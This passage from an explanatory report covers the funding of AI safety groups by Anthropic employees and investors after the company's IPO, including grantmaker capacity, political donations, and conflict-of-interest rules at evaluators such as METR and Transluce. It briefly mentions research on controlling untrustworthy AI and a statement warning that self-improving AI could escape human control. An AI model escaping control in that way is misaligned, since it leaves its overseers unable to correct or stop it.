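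Some safety groups have little reason to expect Anthropic money in any year. A commenter on *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* doesn't expect the company's biggest donors to fund campaigns for a pause in AI development, because those donors are more optimistic about managing without a pause. A donor who favours such campaigns can't count on Anthropic's employees to fund them in 2028, so Kaufman's argument for giving sooner doesn't apply.

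The post includes an argument for holding money back. Its author thinks AI safety groups are underfunded today, but expects most of the money to be best spent later, when AI systems can do much of the research and philanthropists can buy computing power to run them. The author estimates that funding every AI safety nonprofit until superintelligence arrives would cost only about $7 billion in today's money. That figure depends on investments doubling every year while spending grows 1.6-fold. If investments grew no faster than spending, the cost would keep rising with every additional year. Readers objected that nobody can invest hundreds of billions of dollars at such returns, and that borrowing to increase returns could wipe out the fund.

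For most donors, the case for giving early is reasonable but modest. It is strongest for gifts to small organisations that could use the next year to hire. It is weak for donors who would have to give away all their savings based on a forecast.

### Grantmakers and projects

Kumar Garg's warning that large sums are hard to give away well applies to philanthropy in general, and some people think it is exaggerated. A commentary in Fortune (2026) disputes the belief in tech circles that nonprofits lack the talent and speed to use AI wealth, noting that 1.8 million American nonprofits already use about $600 billion a year. Ransohoff agrees that nonprofits could absorb another $50 billion without much trouble, but asks whether these particular donors would find $50 billion worth of projects compelling.

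American charity is large, but AI safety has few organisations to fund and few people who choose among them. The staff numbers in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about 110 full-time jobs across all eleven funders, for an expected $1.8 billion in grants. The *Bulletin* lists the OpenAI Foundation with two people and $250 million. It estimates that about 30 people at Coefficient work directly on AI safety grants, which comes to more than $30 million per person in 2026.

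Funders can handle more money by making larger grants, as Coefficient did when it gave $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems. But a field can't grow that way for long unless new organisations appear. The bulletin lists 226 Coefficient grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. At that size, the $4 billion in the table's high case would mean more than 2,000 grants a year, each for a project that needs someone competent to run it.

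Funders have started to prepare. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving took its present name and reorganised itself into funds that outside donors can join. It seeks donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, more than double the 2024 amount. It has also launched Project Tailwind to encourage more ambitious new AI safety organisations. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025. It may direct $350 million in 2026, an estimate that doubles its total for the first half of the year.

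Smaller funders are trying to find projects earlier. Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme with initial money from Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, plans four rounds a year and a shorter application process. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety careers, began making quick grants to individuals and new projects in 2026. EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund, arguing that the field needs many more funders, evaluators and organisations.

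Reich thinks pooled funds of this kind suit the new donors. In his experience, rich people in Silicon Valley want to be effective, to spend everything in their lifetimes and to avoid employing a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. He sees giving through an organisation such as Coefficient as a way to achieve all three. Berger nevertheless expects well under half of the new AI money to follow Coefficient's advice. In September, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) quoted him as having "basically no idea" how much would come from Anthropic's donors, because they are separate individuals.

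Charities have also been preparing, with some unease. Sam Anschell, who works at Coefficient, urged them in February to expect press attention and invest in "high-integrity conduct" before the money arrives. Another forum writer worried that every organisation would pitch to Anthropic's staff directly, which would waste the staff's time and reward groups for overselling their work.

### Political giving

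A donor-advised fund can't pay for an election campaign, because its money belongs to a public charity, which could lose its tax exemption for backing a candidate. Without this rule, donors could use the fund to deduct campaign spending, which they can't deduct when they pay for it directly. The fund can still pay for policy research.

Employees who want to back candidates therefore use their own taxed income, with no company match. The $401,250 that Transformer counted went to campaigns supporting Alex Bores, Valerie Foushee, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. Bores, a New York assemblyman, ran for Congress in 2026 as a supporter of states' right to regulate AI. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that OpenAI's biggest employee donors had also given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, although OpenAI's president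 opposed his candidacy. Some donors see political giving as a substitute for giving to safety charities. One AI safety researcher reported giving $129,000 in 2025, more than a year's income, to Bores, Wiener and similar causes.

Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action, an advocacy group that works on AI policy, counts towards neither the founders' pledge nor the employees', because the company paid it from its own funds, in two equal gifts in February and July 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the group may use the money only for public education and policy work, not to influence the election of any candidate. Transformer describes Public First Action as a backer of candidates who support AI safety regulation. Both descriptions can be true, since the restriction doesn't apply to the group's other income, and Anthropic's gifts may free some of that income for elections.

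The gifts promote rules that Anthropic advocates, including outside testing of advanced models and tighter controls on chip exports. Someone could reasonably count them as spending on AI safety, and $40 million is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn's main grant programme, gave to the field in 2025. But they are a company's spending to influence the laws that will govern its own industry, so including them would make the charitable total harder to interpret.

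## Whether safety groups can stay independent of Anthropic's donors

Some of the groups that evaluate Anthropic, criticise it or lobby to regulate it may come to depend on gifts from people who work there. The value of those gifts rises and falls with the company's share price, so a group that published a damaging finding about Anthropic could shrink its own budget. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, led work on the February 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. The policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but Transformer quotes Karnofsky as writing that employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

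A group could lose its independence because it holds Anthropic shares or because it fears losing a donor. Donors could also choose to fund the groups that already agree with them, without trying to change any group's opinions.

### Holding Anthropic stock

A charity that keeps donated Anthropic shares becomes an investor in the company. Most charities can avoid this, because a donor-advised fund can sell the stock and send them cash. METR is a nonprofit that tests whether developers could lose control of advanced AI systems. According to its *Why donate?*, it asks most donors of stock to give through the platform every.org, which passes donations on in batches.

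The clearest case of a large charitable holding is that of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who are early investors, not staff. They moved their Anthropic stake, worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit in early 2025, according to a New York Times story excerpted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman said they did this to avoid personally profiting from selling the stock, but declined to name the nonprofit.

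The couple also provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, and Coefficient accounts for more than half of this year's AI safety funding. If the unnamed nonprofit helps pay for Coefficient's grants, many safety groups depend partly on Anthropic's share price even if they have never taken a gift from an Anthropic employee.

Bass (2026), a critic of the company, alleged in September that the nonprofit is Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. He put the stake at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million early in 2025, and said it made up most of the foundation's portfolio. A stake of that size would cover roughly seven years of Coefficient's AI safety grants at the 2026 rate. Two months later, the couple's spokesman still declined to identify the nonprofit, so the allegation remains unconfirmed.

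METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free model access from them. Bass's description of it as an evaluator "on Anthropic's payroll" is therefore wrong about its income. The supporters METR names include pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy but not Coefficient or Good Ventures, though the list is incomplete.

Moskovitz is also freer than an employee to criticise the company. He told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. But if a foundation keeps most of its assets in Anthropic stock, a slowdown that hurt the share price would leave it with less to give. That is a reason to want the holding disclosed, though it doesn't show that the holding has influenced a grant.

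### Fear of losing a donor

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, provides the best figures on dependence. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and none of its revenue came from the companies themselves. Transluce refuses any funding that would give a donor editorial control.

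Those rules stop donors from dictating findings but not from ending their support. Without its Anthropic donors, Transluce would have lost nearly a third of its 2025 revenue. That was before the IPO, when most Anthropic staff had few chances to sell their shares. If a group with the same mix of donors had a $10 million budget, $3.2 million would come from Anthropic employees. If their gifts tripled and its other income stayed flat, the budget would grow to $16.4 million and the employees would provide 59% of it.

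Evidence that such dependence has silenced anyone is much weaker. The case critics cite is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised and published on November 18, the day Anthropic priced its IPO. *The MisAnthropic Statement* concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself, despite its own warnings that such AI could escape human control, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests.

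The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) also lists Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who promotes faster AI development, so not all signatories share the safety movement's aims. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by November 24, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

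Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, has reportedly said that some groups agreed with the statement privately but feared for their relationships or future funding. He named no groups, so outsiders can't ask them. He also had an interest in explaining why more organisations hadn't joined his campaign. A group might also stay silent because it thinks Anthropic is safer than its rivals or wants to keep its access to the company's models. Still, Hendrycks was well placed to hear such concerns, and a group that had them would be unlikely to say so publicly.

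The signatures show that some safety groups will attack Anthropic in public. Besides CAIS's own leaders, the signatories include Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. But Transformer had already judged MIRI unlikely to receive much money from the sale of Anthropic stock, because its views are so far from the company's, so MIRI had little to lose by signing. Groups that expect such money would be a better test, but nobody has published how many of them CAIS approached.

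### Funding people who already agree

A donor can shape the field without pressuring anyone. If Anthropic's employees fund only the groups whose work they find sensible, those groups will grow while others stay small, even if every researcher remains honest.

The field is already close-knit. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave more than $580 million to build it. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote some of Open Philanthropy's best-known reports on AI risk, works at METR. Coefficient has conceded that it holds a "concentrated share" of AI safety funding and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Anthropic's employees may not correct them if, as Smith expects, Coefficient becomes one of the main channels for their giving.

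Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal alone doesn't prove this, because a grantmaker might sincerely think such campaigns don't work. Karnofsky has argued for approaches that get companies to reduce risk without slowing them down. Critics see motivated reasoning in this, but he could hold the same view if he owned no Anthropic shares.

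The press became more interested in these ties in September 2026, after Dario Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of access as employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, partly because METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges added that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time.

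A day later the Washington Examiner published an investigation by Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Its central claim is that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI's harms. This is plausible given who funds the field, but "allies" is broad enough to cover both Moskovitz, who wants Anthropic to slow down, and an employee whose savings depend on the company's growth.

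The critics also disagree about how the money biases safety groups. Bass thinks it makes them exaggerate the danger of AI, which brings regulation that helps Anthropic. Elmore thinks it keeps the field too gentle with the company. Both could be right about different groups, but a reader can't tell from the funding alone whether a particular warning is too strong or too weak.

### The donors' own incentives

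Employees who give away their shares may still want those shares to be worth more. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, discussed this incentive when he left Open Philanthropy after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that he would try to stay financially comfortable with quitting or with his equity losing its value, but he recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives".

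Drake Thomas, who was on Anthropic's pretraining team as of October 2024, pledged half his equity and later wondered whether political giving would have done more good. A reader asked why he would take equity at all, arguing that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it isn't. Thomas answered for himself.

Thomas agreed that pledged money is "still a source of bias", but thought his own shares added very little bias. His colleagues hold far more equity than he does and want to fund much the same causes, so he thought that even with no shares he would have had 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. He also said he didn't notice his equity affecting him when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. He thought friends, colleagues and even the choice between living in Berkeley and San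 Francisco distort people's thinking far more.

Another commenter replied that people often don't notice what influences them. Thomas accepted that outsiders should find this risk plausible, but remained confident about his own case. His comparison with social pressure may well be right, but it doesn't remove the financial incentive. One reader concluded that employees should refuse the equity and also plan for the social bias.

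The 99% argument applies to anyone who wants those causes funded, including people at the groups that receive the money, whether or not they work at Anthropic. Thomas thought most of his readers were in a similar position. Rules about who may hold shares can't remove this interest in Anthropic's success. A researcher at a safety nonprofit who owns no stock may still hope that Anthropic does well, because its success would pay for work the researcher cares about.

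In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith gave a more troubled answer than Thomas's. He agreed that the conflict was real, especially for leaders, who have the most equity and influence. Refusing the shares would do much to remove it, but he also valued what the money could do for charity and for his own freedom and family. He decided to accept the equity for now and to reconsider as his role changed. He also wondered whether companies should pay safety staff entirely in cash. He noted that if they simply paid those staff less, some good researchers would choose other jobs.

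### Reasons for less concern

The risk from holding stock is the easiest to remove. Once a fund can sell its shares, it can give a charity cash. A later fall in Anthropic's share price won't reduce the cash the charity already has, though the charity may still worry about next year's gift.

There are also many Anthropic donors, so a group that offends one might keep the others. This protection is limited, because early staff direct most of the matched money and, according to Thomas, employees' giving preferences are "extremely correlated".

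Still, these donors don't all share the company's views. Several Anthropic employees signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Carlsmith wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose the risks that Anthropic does. People with these views might well fund Anthropic's critics, though there is little public record of which groups they support. The closest parallel is at OpenAI, where employees gave heavily to a congressional candidate whom the company's president opposed.

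The strongest reply is that refusing the money can also reduce how much work a group does. METR can turn down employees' gifts because it has other large supporters, including several foundations and The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. A new group may not have such supporters. If Transluce had refused its Anthropic donors in 2025 and found no replacements, it would have been a more independent evaluator but could have done about a third less work.

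### Safeguards

Safety groups have adopted very different rules:

| Organisation | Rule on money from AI developers and their staff |
|---|---|
| METR | Takes no company money and no gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies |
| Transluce | May take both, but publishes the percentage of revenue from each |
| Apollo Research | Charges companies for evaluations, but takes no other grants or investments from them |
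| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Takes no money from frontier developers and currently none from their employees |
| Epoch AI | Takes money from large AI companies |
| CAIS, FAR AI and MIRI | Had no published policy on gifts from frontier companies' employees as of March 2026 |

The Tarbell Center publishes Transformer, the source for the last three rows, and Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

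Disclosure is the easiest safeguard. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and Transluce designed its policy to comply. Readers of its evaluations can see how much of its revenue depends on Anthropic's staff and judge the findings accordingly. But disclosure doesn't make Transluce any less vulnerable to losing those donors.

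Capping the share of funding from any one source limits the damage if donors leave. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, explained in a forum post that METR used to accept gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the gifts together made up less than 50% of its funding and none came from senior decision-makers. A cap like this works better when it counts a company's employees together, because twenty colleagues giving 2% each can leave a group as exposed as one donor giving 40%. But 50% is a high limit, since a group near it would lose almost half its budget if the gifts stopped.

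METR has since replaced the cap with its ban. The ban's words "at the direction of" matter because a grant from a donor-advised fund formally comes from the charity that runs the fund, not from the employee. A ban that covered only employees' own gifts would miss most of the money in Anthropic's equity donation program. But METR's published wording doesn't mention investors, so it wouldn't obviously exclude someone in Moskovitz's position.

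Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) similarly specifies that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that received Anthropic shares would therefore have to sell or refuse them. It is less clear whether a group like Transluce would count as financially dependent, because its money comes from employees, not the company. Apollo Research's rule on grants leaves the same question open, because it concerns the organisations being evaluated rather than their employees. However, Apollo bars its staff from any evaluation in which they have a financial interest.

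Pooled funds put a grantmaker between the donor and the group. Because the grantmaker chooses the recipients, a group that criticises Anthropic may not know whose money it might lose. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic agreed in September to pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

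How well pooling donations works depends on who runs the fund. Coefficient has professional grantmakers and some distance from individual donors, but sending it more money would concentrate the field's funding further, and its main backers put their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit they won't name. Several competing funds would protect critics better than one large fund if each published its sources of money and its grantmakers' conflicts of interest. They would also need to fund some groups that most of their donors disagree with, or Anthropic's employees could still end up funding only the views they already hold.
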